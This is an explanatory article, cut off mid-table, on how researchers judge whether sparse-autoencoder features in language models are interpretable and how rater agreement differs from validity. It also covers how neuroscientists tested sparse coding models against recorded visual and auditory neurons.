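# Human ratings of feature interpretability and what rater agreement shows

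## Sparse features and what "interpretable" can mean

In human ratings of feature interpretability, a person looks at the inputs that one inner part of a neural network responds to and judges whether they make sense together. The part is usually a feature, which is a direction or unit in the activity of a network, or of a brain, that responds to some inputs and not to others. Papers on sparse autoencoders, the most common tool for finding features, also call a feature a "latent".

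Researchers collect human ratings because their tools now produce thousands or millions of features, and no formula determines which of them correspond to anything. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) wrote that they trusted no metric more than human judgement. But "interpretable" covers at least five different properties, and a feature can have some but not others.

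### Why single neurons are hard to read

An artificial neuron produces one number, its activation, for each input. When researchers collect the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, they often find no common theme. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in Inception v1, an image-recognition network, that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. In a small language model, they found one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages browsers send to web servers) and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic because they respond to several unrelated kinds of input.

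Superposition is the usual explanation for why one neuron is active for many unrelated things. A layer of 512 neurons has only 512 independent directions, but text contains far more than 512 things worth tracking. If few of those things occur at once, a network can give each its own combination of neurons and tolerate some overlap. Each neuron then takes part in many combinations. When several things occur together, their combinations add up. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, gave an image network a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball and a picture of both. The network's activity for the third picture was close to the sum of its activity for the first two.

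Superposition is probably not the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues give a small calculation in which a neuron becomes polysemantic without it. A model has a single on-off neuron and must predict the next word in four equally common contexts, A to D, each followed by its own word. If the neuron fires only in context A, the model predicts that word perfectly and guesses among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires in A and B, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron. A mixed unit can be what the network actually uses, even if people find it hard to interpret.

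### How a sparse autoencoder makes features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a few active features at a time. Its first half, the encoder, takes the list of activations (512 numbers, say), computes one weighted sum for each feature (4,096 of them, say) and sets every negative result to zero. What remains above zero is the feature's activation on that input. The second half, the decoder, stores one direction per feature and adds the directions up in proportion to the activations:

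$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the original list of activations, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the activation of feature $i$, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is its direction and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant offset. Training reduces the squared error of the rebuilt list plus a penalty on the sum of the feature activations. The penalty makes the code sparse by pushing most of the $f_i$ to zero on any given input.

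To see what the penalty does, suppose a layer has two neurons, with activations (3, 4), and the SAE has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two features together reconstruct the activations exactly, at strengths 3 and 4, and so does the third alone, at strength 5. The penalty sums the strengths, so it is 7 for the first two features and 5 for the third, and training favours using the third alone. Someone looking only at the neurons would see that both were active and learn little from that.

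Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a one-layer language model and learned dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models, and learned dictionaries of up to 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 of these features were active on any one token (a word or piece of a word).

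The training objective for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) rewards accurate reconstruction and few active features, and researchers hope that interpretable features emerge as a by-product. They often do, though not evenly. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested hundreds of SAEs and found that the features with the largest share of the total activation were systematically less interpretable. In the median SAE, the ten features that fired most often made up 7.8% of the activation on an input. The judges were language models, not people, so the finding is indirect evidence about what human raters would see. Still, it would be a mistake to assume that every SAE feature responds to only one thing.

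### What a rater sees

Instead of the direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, which is only a column of numbers, a rater sees a page of short passages with each token shaded by how strongly the feature is active there, or, for an image network, a set of pictures. For one well-known feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues report that the strongest activations are nearly all on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, while weaker ones include other bridges, monuments and nearby tourist attractions. They trained the SAE on text alone, but the feature also fires on photographs of the bridge.

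Some pages also list the tokens that the feature promotes, meaning those that become more likely to come next when the feature is active. These tokens can change how a rater interprets the inputs. One feature in *Towards Monosemanticity* fires most strongly on "the" in mathematical prose, but also on words like "special" and "this", which seem to have little in common. The promoted tokens include "denominator" and "latter". Taking these into account, Bricken and colleagues interpret the feature as predicting the rest of a noun phrase in mathematical text.

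The choice of passages matters at least as much. A feature's activation ranges from just above zero to its maximum, and passages from different parts of that range can make it look like a different feature. Bricken and colleagues showed this with a feature that responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, but that share rises from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% where its activation is above 5. A rater shown passages from the top of the range would see almost only Arabic, while one shown passages from the bottom would see mostly other text and might reasonably call the feature noise.

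### Five properties under one word

In the simplest sense, a feature is "interpretable" if it is coherent, meaning that the inputs that activate it look alike. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026), a study of SAEs for image networks, uses a version of this as its main measure, the similarity among the images that activate a feature most strongly. This is convenient because no one has to say what the images have in common, but similarity depends on context. Klindt and colleagues give the example of "apple, orange, android", where "android" is the odd one out if the topic is fruit and "orange" is if the topic is operating systems. A rater's sense of coherence therefore depends partly on which context comes to mind, and the other examples on the page strongly influence that.

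Nameability is a stricter standard, since a person must be able to put into words what the inputs share. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, treats this as a requirement for practical interpretability, because someone has to identify the concept in natural language before the feature is useful to people. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, deny that naming is necessary. They consider a feature interpretable if a person can grasp its meaning intuitively and so tell activating examples from non-activating ones.

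They describe a third property, predictability, meaning that a person who has seen some examples can say which new inputs will activate the feature. A prediction can be wrong because the feature activates when the person expects it not to, or because it fails to activate when the person expects it to. Looking at activating examples reveals only the first kind of error, because inputs that don't activate the feature aren't shown.

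Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for the second kind. For each feature in an SAE on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, they gave another language model 15 activating excerpts and had it write ten similar ones. Then they checked how many of the new texts activated the feature. Most features did well. But among 1,347 features that had scored at least 0.9 on a standard automated interpretability test, 82 activated on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

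To test whether the new texts were just bad imitations, Tian and colleagues had people compare texts with a feature's real examples, without knowing where each text came from. The raters called 79% of the texts that had failed to activate the feature "indistinguishable" from the real examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it. So these features have coherent examples, but a person who relied on those examples would confidently predict activations that don't occur. It is less clear how common such features are. The 82 features are about 6% of the high scorers, but the study had first dropped features that were too rare or that stopped firing on shortened excerpts, which left 2,061 of the 10,000 it had sampled.

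Description accuracy is how well a particular sentence about a feature fits its activations. It differs from predictability, because a perfectly predictable feature can have a bad description. Templeton and colleagues give an example in which the description improves while the feature stays the same. The feature fired on a misspelt variable name, "rihgt", in a Python program, which suggested the description "Python typos". But it also fired on similar bugs in C and Scheme, so that was too narrow. It ignored typos in English prose, which ruled out "typos", and it fired on a division by zero, which ruled out "typos in code". They settled on "errors in code", but added that they had not shown that the feature covers every kind of error.

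A low accuracy score can thus be the describer's fault, which is Paulo and Belrose's main complaint about studies that generate a description and then grade it. Fixing the vocabulary in advance does not remove the difficulty. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) defines interpretability in image networks as a match between features and concepts that people have already marked in the pictures. The study acknowledges that the match can be no better than the annotations. A feature for something the annotators didn't mark will look uninterpretable.

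All of this concerns what activates a feature. Causal fit concerns whether changing the feature's activation changes the network's output in the way the description suggests. This is a separate question because an SAE learns from activations alone. As Bricken and colleagues point out, it could in theory pick up patterns in the data that have no bearing on how the network works. Sometimes the fit is striking. When Templeton and colleagues fixed the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum activation, the model started to identify itself as the bridge.

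That seems to be far from the general rule. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave features in two Gemma 2 models an input score and an output score. The input score is the share of a feature's top activating tokens that are also among the tokens it should promote, judging by its weights. The output score measures how much amplifying the feature actually boosts the tokens it should promote. Few features scored high on both. A feature that fires on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. When strongly amplified, it made the model repeat "school", as though the text so far had ended in "primary". A feature that promotes "hair" had an output score of 0.81 and an input score of 0. An input score of 0 means only that the words that most activate the feature differ from the ones it promotes, and those words may still form a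 sensible pattern.

Some effects would not show up in a list of promoted words. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out that a feature can have a precise job in steering attention (the mechanism by which a model draws on other positions in the text) without matching any recognisable word on either side. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) argues that what a feature appears to represent does not reveal how a change to the feature spreads through the rest of the model. Even a good rater cannot judge causal fit from a page of shaded passages.

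### Three hard cases

The first case is a real feature that looked uninterpretable. In the smallest dictionary that Bricken and colleagues trained, one feature responded to base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. In the next larger one, that feature had split into three. One preferred letters within base64 strings, another preferred digits, and the third, labeled A/1/1544, followed no obvious rule. The clue was that it fired especially strongly on the token ICAgICAg, which is base64 for six spaces in a row. On closer inspection, the feature seemed to respond to base64 strings that encode ASCII text (plain readable characters) rather than images or other data.

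The evidence is fairly good, though it comes from the top of the activation range. The strongest examples for A/1/1544 contained stretches that decode to ASCII text, and none of the strongest examples for the other two features did. Decoding takes some judgement, because base64 works in groups of four characters and an excerpt can start mid-group. The stretches were therefore chosen to give the most printable characters. This procedure favours finding text, so the evidence rests mainly on the comparison with the other two features.

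Ordinary raters would judge A/1/1544 coherent, since every example is a string of base64, but they would say the same of the two features beside it. Most would name it "base64", which is too broad. Almost nobody could predict by eye which new strings activate the feature, while anyone with a decoder could make a decent attempt. Nameability and predictability therefore depend on the rater and the rater's tools as well as on the feature. If four raters out of five wrote "no pattern" and one correctly wrote "encoded text", both the average score and the agreement would be poor.

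In the second case, raters can recognise what a feature responds to but cannot describe it, just as it is easy to recognise a cousin in a crowd but very hard to describe her well enough for a stranger to find her. The feature might respond to a texture or a tone of voice. If three raters label it "wistful", "nostalgic" and "regretful", a study that compares labels will count this as disagreement, even though all three make the same choices when they sort new passages.

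Whether SAE features are like this is less certain. Paulo and Belrose found that people can pick the odd text out of five well above chance without first writing a description. The task therefore doesn't require a written description, but participants could have had one in mind. Tian and colleagues report perhaps stronger evidence. In early trials, they gave the text-writing model an automatically generated description along with the examples, and the new texts activated the feature less often than those written from the examples alone. They attributed this to overly general descriptions. The descriptions therefore left out something that the examples conveyed, though better descriptions might have included it.

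A feature can have a short, accurate description and still lack coherence. For example, a feature might fire on every text about cats and every invoice, and on nothing else. "Cats or invoices" describes it in plain words, and a person who has read that description can predict every activation. If the feature also promotes cat words and invoice words, the description fits its causal effects too. But cats and invoices are unrelated, so this is a textbook example of a polysemantic feature.

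A careless test would fail even to confirm a feature's description. Zhang and Wang discuss a hypothetical feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, on about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of 1,000 tokens would miss it about 90% of the time (0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.90), and the description "never fires" would then get a perfect score. Adding many activating examples fixes this problem, but the test still can't distinguish this feature from a feature for one thing, because it doesn't penalize an "or" in the description.

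To rule such features out, researchers have to treat one concept as better than two. Klindt and colleagues openly assume that a neuron selective for elephants is more interpretable than one that responds to elephants and balls. A practical reason for this preference is that, as Zhang and Wang argue, nobody can tell from an active mixed feature alone which of its concepts is responsible. But in the calculation with contexts A to D, the mixed unit served the model best. A unit could therefore be faithful to the network but less interpretable, and a rater who marks the mixed unit down is describing how well people can understand it, not how well it serves the model.

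Two things that seem unrelated may also have a connection. Perhaps the feature responds to the paperwork of veterinary clinics. A rater who thinks of this will score the feature higher than one who does not, and neither can show from the examples alone that the other is wrong. A new input can rule out this explanation, for example if the feature also fires on a plumber's invoice.

### Agreement, reliability and validity

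Agreement is how closely raters' scores for the same item match. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items, rather than from the raters or the examples they happened to get. Validity is whether a score measures what its users claim it measures.

High agreement usually comes with high reliability, but not always. If two raters give every feature a 5, they agree completely, but their scores don't distinguish one feature from another. Validity is separate from both. Suppose two raters score four imaginary features from 1 to 5 for "responds to a single kind of thing", after seeing only the ten strongest examples of each.

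| Strongest examples | Rest of the activation range | Rater 1 | Rater 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | Cats | 5 | 5 |
| Cats | Invoices | 5 | 5 |
| Court rulings | Court rulings and contracts | 4 | 4 |
| No visible pattern | No visible pattern | 1 | 1 |

The raters agree on every item. Suppose they would also give the same scores next week with ten other examples from the top of the range. The scores are then perfectly reliable but still invalid for the stated purpose, because the cats-and-invoices feature gets full marks. Now suppose the same raters see examples from the whole range, and both lower that feature from 5 to 2 and again agree on every item. Any statistic based only on how well the raters match would be perfect both times.

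Bricken and colleagues report that many polysemantic neurons appear to respond to one thing if people look only at the strongest examples, but that lower activations show they respond to several. For their human scoring, they divided each feature's activation range into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from all of them.

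## How neuroscience tests sparse codes against recorded responses

Visual neuroscientists began comparing learned sparse features with real neurons in the 1990s. They learn features from natural images or sounds, record from cells in an animal's brain, and measure how well the features match the recorded responses, so the method doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of whether a feature makes sense.

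Most of this work concerns simple cells in primary visual cortex (V1), the first part of the cortex to process what the eyes see. A simple cell's receptive field is a map of how light at each point in view changes the cell's firing, with positive values where light raises it and negative values where light lowers it. These maps are localised, covering only a small part of the view, and oriented, with light and dark stripes at a particular angle. They are also bandpass, so the cell responds to detail of a certain coarseness but not to anything much finer or coarser.

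### The sparse coding objective

Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, proposed that two requirements are enough to produce these shapes. A code for images should preserve the information in them, and it should use few active features for any one image. Earlier attempts to learn receptive fields from images had not produced a full set with all three properties. Olshausen and Field took small patches from photographs and minimised one quantity over them:

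$$E = \sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y) - \sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)\Big]^2 + \lambda \sum_i S\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $I(x,y)$ is the brightness of the patch at point $(x,y)$. Each $\phi_i$ is a picture the size of the patch and serves as the direction of feature $i$, and $a_i$ is the feature's activation. As in a sparse autoencoder, the first term is the squared error of the reconstruction and the second is a penalty on activity. The constant $\lambda$ sets how heavily the penalty counts relative to the error, and $\sigma$ sets the scale of the activations.

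The function $S$ sets the penalty for each pattern of activity. Olshausen and Field tried $|x|$, $\log(1+x^2)$ and $-e^{-x^2}$, and all three gave similar features. With $\log(1+x^2)$ and $\sigma = 1$, if one feature has an activation of 5 and another has 0, the total penalty is ln 26, about 3.26. If both have an activation of about 3.54, the squares of the activations still add up to 25, but the penalty is 2 ln 13.5, about 5.21. The penalty is therefore lower when the activity is concentrated in one feature.

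Learning alternates between two steps. For each patch, the algorithm holds the features fixed and searches for the activations that minimize $E$. Then it adjusts the features slightly to lower $E$ on average over many patches. A sparse autoencoder replaces the search with a single pass through its encoder. The penalty would also fall if every feature grew larger and every activation shrank to compensate, so Olshausen and Field rescaled the features during training so that every activation kept the same variance.

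A sparse code with 192 features was trained on 16 × 16 pixel patches from ten photographs of landscapes in the American northwest. The photographs were first filtered to boost fine detail, because coarse variation in brightness would otherwise have dominated the squared error. After about 400,000 presentations, the vast majority of the features were localised, oriented and selective for one scale. The reconstruction error was 10% of the image variance.

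Suppose a patch contains the border between a dark tree trunk and a bright sky. Such shapes give a sparse code because a single short strip, light on one side and dark on the other, can match a stretch of that border. Single pixels would need an active feature for every pixel along the border, and gratings that fill the whole patch would need to be combined in large numbers so that they add up at the border and cancel elsewhere.

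Principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions along which images vary most, does not produce such strips. It uses only how pairs of pixels vary together, which doesn't capture edges. Olshausen and Field point out that its components look the same if the images' phases are scrambled, which destroys the edges but keeps the strength of every spatial frequency.

They also checked that their algorithm does not produce edges from every kind of image. It learned pixels from artificial images made of isolated pixels, and gratings from images made of gratings. So the strips reflect the structure of natural images at least as much as the method.

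### Resemblance by eye

Olshausen and Field mapped each feature much as a physiologist maps a cell, by presenting a spot at every position and recording the activation. The maps looked like the receptive fields of simple cells. On average, the features responded to a range of spatial frequencies 1.1 octaves wide (an octave is a doubling of frequency), compared with about 1.5 octaves for simple cells. They were also 1.3 times as long as they were wide on average, compared with about twice for simple cells. Olshausen and Field called these figures "reasonably similar".

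Comparing shapes is a lenient test. Two panels of striped patches can look alike simply because both contain stripes, and an average length of 1.3 could come from nearly identical features or from a mix of round and very long ones. The shapes also leave out much of what V1 cells do. Olshausen and Field acknowledged that they had not explained why some simple cells prefer one direction of motion, or how the more nonlinear cells at later stages of the visual pathway respond.

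### Comparing whole populations

In *Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields*, Ringach (2002) compared the full range of receptive field shapes in macaque V1 with the models' predictions. Anaesthetised monkeys viewed random sequences of gratings, and Ringach worked out from each cell's spikes how strongly each grating drove the cell. Adding up the gratings, each weighted by that strength, gives a map of the cell's receptive field.

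Small eye movements could ruin such a map. A typical cell in this part of the visual field prefers about 4 cycles per degree, where a cycle is one light stripe and one dark stripe, so each cycle covers 15 minutes of arc. If the eye moves by 2 minutes of arc, the pattern shifts by 2/15 of a cycle, or 48°. Ringach discarded 37 of 107 measurements because the eyes or the fitted maps appeared unstable, leaving 70 cells.

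Each map was then reduced to a few numbers by fitting a Gabor function, a striped wave that fades out with distance from its centre:

$$h(x,y) = A\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{x^2}{2\sigma_x^2}-\frac{y^2}{2\sigma_y^2}\right)\cos(2\pi f x + \varphi)$$

The axes are rotated so that $x$ runs across the stripes and $y$ along them. The number of stripes per degree is $f$, while $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ set how far the pattern extends in each direction. Ringach plotted every cell by $n_x = \sigma_x f$ and $n_y = \sigma_y f$, which measure the extent in cycles of the wave. A cell with $f = 4$ and $\sigma_x = 0.1$ degrees has $n_x = 0.4$. These numbers don't depend on the size, position or angle of the field, so we can use them to directly compare cells measured in degrees with model features measured in pixels.

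The macaque cells lay roughly along a curve, from round blobs with small values of both numbers to long fields with several stripes. The sparse coding features did not follow this curve. Most had too many stripes, and almost none were blobs, which were common among the macaque cells. Independent component analysis, a related method that looks for features with statistically independent activations, matched the cells no better. Nearly all its features had the same shape and differed only in size, position and angle.

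The mismatch would have been easy to miss by eye, since every feature shown looked like some real cell. But Ringach thought it was premature to reject the theories. The predicted shapes depend on the algorithm, which training images are used and how they are filtered, and researchers had hardly explored those options.

Rehn and Sommer (2006), in *A network that uses few active neurones to code visual input*, attributed the mismatch to the form of the sparseness penalty. A smooth penalty keeps total activity low but can leave many units slightly active. Their model instead adds a fixed penalty $\theta$ for each active unit, regardless of its activation, which directly limits the number of active units. A unit with activation $a$ can lower the error term by at most $a^2/2$, so activating it can reduce the total objective only if $a$ exceeds $\sqrt{2\theta}$. At their setting of $\theta = 0.31$,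 units with an activation below about 0.79 should stay inactive.

One study compared 146 of Ringach's macaque cells with 447 units from its new model and 302 from its own version of the 1996 model. The new model produced blobs, edge detectors and fields with many stripes, in a distribution much closer to the monkeys'. The older model produced mainly edge detectors.

This is good evidence that a sparse code can produce the full range of shapes, but weaker evidence that the brain uses one. Rehn and Sommer chose $\theta$ for each model by trying values across several orders of magnitude and keeping the one whose receptive fields best matched the recordings. They tuned both models this way, so the comparison between them is reasonably fair, but the match to the monkey recordings is partly a result of the tuning. Ringach found that sparse coding gave too many stripes, while Rehn and Sommer reported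 that their version lacked fields with many stripes. This discrepancy is unexplained, but the studies used different implementations, which suggests that this part of the result depends on details of the training.

Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese (2011), in *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons*, addressed another objection to the earlier models. Changing a single connection in those models required information about the activity and connections of all the other units, which a real synapse is unlikely to have. They built a network of 1,536 spiking units in which each connection changes according to its current strength and the activity of the two cells it joins. Trained on natural images, the network learned blobs, striped fields and long edge detectors.

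The evidence for a match is that 299 model fields span the region occupied by the macaque cells. Spanning the region is a weaker test than matching the distribution, because a model that produced every possible shape in equal numbers would also span it. The fitting procedure converged for only 116 of the 250 macaque fields in the dataset, so the comparison does not cover the other 134.

Adding occlusion to the model also produces blobs, or round receptive fields. Ordinary sparse coding adds overlapping objects together, whereas in real scenes the nearer object hides the other. *Are V1 Simple Cells Optimized for Visual Occlusions?* (2013) compared a standard model with one that includes occlusion, and only the occlusion model consistently produced a high percentage of round fields. The study also found high percentages in recordings from macaques, ferrets and mice.

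There are at least three ways to fix the failure Ringach found, and the shapes alone are not enough to tell which is correct. All three studies also took their macaque data from Ringach. These shared data are a useful benchmark, but the three successes on them are not independent confirmations.

### From images to speech

If sparse coding is a general principle of the brain, it should work for other senses. Carlson, Ming and DeWeese (2012), in *Sparse Codes for Speech Predict Spectrotemporal Receptive Fields in the Inferior Colliculus*, applied it to recorded speech and compared the resulting features with cells in the inferior colliculus, a midbrain relay between the ear and the cortex. The receptive field of such a cell shows which sound frequencies raise or lower its firing, and how long before the response they occur.

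Carlson and colleagues converted the speech into spectrograms, which show the power at each frequency over time, and cut them into 216-millisecond segments. They reduced each segment from 6,400 numbers to 200 and learned sets of 100 to 800 features. Some features corresponded to known elements of speech, such as the evenly spaced harmonics of a voice. Others were small checkerboards of raised and lowered firing, which resemble published receptive fields from the midbrain of gerbils and cats. Carlson and colleagues say no earlier theory had predicted these checkerboards.

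Most of the features learned from speech look nothing like those learned from images. This counters a possible criticism of the work on vision, that sparse coding might produce striped patches from any input. Carlson and colleagues emphasise that they did not fit the model to the recordings. They varied only the number of features, the type of sparseness penalty and the way they converted the sound, in about eight combinations.

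Carlson and colleagues' test of the match is closer to Olshausen and Field's than to Ringach's. They placed selected cells beside selected features and judged the resemblance by eye. The features resembled cells at several stages of hearing, including the thalamus and the cortex, so the match isn't specific to the inferior colliculus. A simplified model of the ear, meant to be more realistic than the plain spectrogram, gave worse matches.

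They did make one comparison across whole populations. Cells in the inferior colliculus that resolve rapid changes in time tend to resolve pitch less finely, and vice versa. The largest set of features learned from spectrograms showed the same trade-off, while a much smaller set learned with the model of the ear did not. The two sets differed in both size and how the sound was processed, so it is unclear from this comparison which difference was responsible.

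### Predicting responses to new stimuli

Two cells with similar receptive fields can still respond differently to a photograph, so predicting the responses themselves is a stricter test of a model than matching receptive fields. Researchers show an animal a large set of images and compute how strongly each of the model's features activates on each image. They use most of the images to fit a formula that converts these activations into a neuron's firing, then use the formula to predict the neuron's firing on the remaining images.

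Convolutional neural networks are among the best predictors of responses in macaque V1, but the components they learn from recordings are often noisy and hard to interpret. In *Complexity and diversity in sparse code priors improve receptive field characterization*, Wu, Rockwell and colleagues (2021) instead used a varied set of features already learned from natural scenes as the predictors' first stage. They report that this improved the description of the cells' receptive fields.

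No model can predict everything a neuron does, because the neuron responds differently each time the same image appears. The noise ceiling is the best score that any model could reach given this variation. To derive it, write the spike count on trial $r$ of image $s$ as

$$y_{sr} = \mu_s + \varepsilon_{sr}$$

where $\mu_s$ is the neuron's true average response to the image and $\varepsilon_{sr}$ is random noise, independent from trial to trial. Researchers usually average over $n$ trials, which divides the variance of the noise by $n$. The averages then vary from image to image for two reasons, because the true responses differ and because some noise remains:

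$$\text{variance of the averages} = \sigma^2_{\text{signal}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{n}$$

A perfect model would predict every $\mu_s$ exactly and would still miss the remaining noise. If the score is the share of the variance that a model explains, the ceiling is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}/n}$$

Suppose an imaginary neuron sees five held-out images twice each, and a model predicts its average spike count:

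| Image | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Average | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| B | 8 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| D | 12 | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| E | 11 | 17 | 14 | 14 |

Half the squared difference between two trials estimates the variance of the noise. This is 8 for each of the first four images and 18 for the last, for an average of 10. Averaging two trials halves the noise variance to 5. The five averages have a variance of 20. Subtracting 5 leaves 15 for the signal, so the ceiling is 15/20, or 0.75.

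The model's errors are 4, −2, 2, −4 and 0 spikes, with a mean square of 8, so its score is 1 − 8/20, or 0.60. Because the ceiling is 0.75, the model captures 0.60/0.75, or 80%, of what any model could capture, even though it misses 40% of the variance in the recorded responses. With one trial per image, the ceiling for the same neuron would have been 15/25, or 0.60, and with ten trials it would have been 15/16, or about 0.94.

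Raw prediction scores are hard to interpret. Olshausen's talk slides, *What the other 85% of V1 is doing*, show a V1 cell whose responses to time-varying natural images had a correlation of only 0.362 with a receptive-field model's predictions. The model may be bad or the cell may be noisy, and only repeated trials can distinguish the two.

Ringach used a related correction to check how well Gabor functions fit the receptive fields. Ringach estimated the noise from the variance of each map at a delay of zero, before the stimulus could have affected the cell, and subtracted it from the total variance. The variance that the Gabor function failed to fit was then divided by the result. Because the unfitted part still contains noise, this tends to make the fit look worse than it is. For the imaginary neuron, the same formula would give 8/15, or 53% unexplained, instead of 20%.

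The ceiling is an estimate, and one based on five images would be very rough. It also assumes that the noise is independent from trial to trial. If both trials of an image fell in a period when the animal was unusually alert, the extra spikes would count as signal and the ceiling would be too high.

Even a score at the ceiling would not show that the model has the right features. Suppose a neuron's response is exactly 2 times the activation of feature 1 plus 3 times the activation of feature 2. A second model with two mixed features, feature 1 plus feature 2 and feature 1 minus feature 2, makes the same predictions by giving them weights of 2.5 and −0.5. If features 1 and 2 each responded to one kind of thing, the mixed features would respond to both kinds, yet the two models would get the same score. Matching each neuron to a single feature avoids this problem but may reject good features,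 because real neurons combine them.

### Other theories and other cells

Many objectives besides sparseness produce features like those of recorded cells, so even a close match would not show that the brain optimizes for sparseness. *Nonlinear Hebbian learning as a unifying principle* (2016) gives a mathematical reason. In Hebbian learning, a connection grows stronger when the cells on both sides of it are active together. The paper shows that sparse coding, independent component analysis and models of changing synapses can all be rewritten as versions of this rule in which the output passes through a nonlinear function. For natural images, a broad class of such functions leads to oriented receptive fields. Rehn and Sommer also list models that produce fields like those of simple cells but have quite different aims, such as finding features that change slowly over time.

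Earlier experiments had recorded how six kinds of abnormal visual input change receptive fields in growing animals. Hunt, Dayan and Goodhill (2013), in *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes*, applied three sparse coding models to the same kinds of input. All three reproduced the changes about equally well in every condition. This is stronger evidence for sparse coding in general than matching normal cells, because the models had to reproduce the effects of an intervention. But it gives little reason to prefer one model over another.

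A more direct test is to check whether V1 cells are active only rarely, and the evidence is mixed. For *The Sparseness of Neuronal Responses in Ferret Primary Visual Cortex*, Tolhurst, Smyth and Thompson (2009) showed natural scenes to anaesthetised ferrets and recorded from 89 cells. Twelve responded to fewer than 5% of the images, as expected from a very sparse code, but half responded to more than 25%.

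Other recordings show that activity in ferret V1 becomes less sparse as the animal develops, although one would expect a brain learning a sparse code to show the opposite trend. *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes* (Zylberberg and DeWeese, 2013) showed that some sparse coding models also become less sparse during training. This removes the contradiction but makes the theory harder to test, because for those models neither trend would count as evidence against it.

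The recorded cells may also be unrepresentative. The first problem Olshausen lists with the standard view of V1 is biased sampling, since electrodes pick up some kinds of neurons more readily than others. Olshausen estimates that researchers have studied about 40% of the cells and that their models explain 30 to 40% of the variance in those cells' responses. Multiplying the two gives 12 to 16%, which leaves roughly the "other 85%" in the title. These estimates are rough, but they show that a model could match the usual sample of cells well and still leave most of V1 unexplained.

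A later survey of mice at the Allen Institute for Brain Science had a similar result. According to Lab Manager's *Visual Neurons Don't Work the Way Scientists Thought, Study Finds*, fewer than 10% of about 60,000 neurons responded as the textbook model predicts. About two-thirds of the others responded reliably but more selectively than the model predicts, and the remaining third did not respond reliably to any of the stimuli. Saskia de Vries, one of the survey's leaders, told Technology Networks, in *Nine Out of Ten Visual Neurons Don't Work the Way We Thought*, that the cells that fit the model are "a very small fraction of all neurons in the cortex". The proportion may well differ in monkeys.

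### A measured response to match

More recent work also applies the method in reverse, starting from the recordings. Klindt and colleagues apply the idea of superposition to both brains and artificial networks, and propose using sparse coding to recover the underlying variables. They describe earlier work in which combinations of recorded neurons were on average more coherent than single neurons, both in artificial networks and in data from animals viewing images.

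Features learned from recordings will match those recordings to some extent simply because the algorithm fitted them. Comparing them with other neurons or held-out images can test how well the features generalise, but not whether they are the true underlying variables, which nobody knows. Klindt and colleagues therefore use measures of interpretability as a substitute.

The comparison is more demanding for features learned from images alone. For image A in the table, the model predicted 6 spikes and the neuron averaged 2, an error of 4. The remaining noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{5}$, about 2.2 spikes, so this one error suggests the model is wrong about that image but could be due to chance. More trials would reduce the noise and show which is true.

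If someone rates a feature's interpretability 4 out of 5, there is no measured value, like those 2 spikes, to compare the 4 with. Ratings from more people would show how much the scores vary, much as repeated trials do for a neuron, but they would not provide that value.

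## When people judge features found in brain and word data

Features can predict recorded responses well without making sense to people. The clearest evidence comes from features of words. *Learning Effective and Interpretable Semantic Models using Non-Negative Sparse Embedding* (Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell, 2012) compared two ways of representing each word as a list of numbers, both based on how often words occur together. Singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard factorisation, finds the directions along which the data vary most and gives each word a positive or negative value on each one. Non-negative sparse embedding is a form of sparse coding that allows no negative values and makes most values zero.

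According to a 2025 review by Klindt and colleagues, sparse features and SVD did about equally well at predicting both people's behaviour and signals from functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. But on a test of interpretability, in which people had to spot the word that didn't belong among a feature's top words, precision was 92.33% for the sparse features and 46.33% for SVD with 300 dimensions.

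Replacing two features with their sum and difference leaves predictions unchanged, but it can make the features much harder to understand. Suppose one pair of features consists of "animals" and "tools", and another pair consists of their sum and their difference:

| Word | Animals | Tools | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| horse | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
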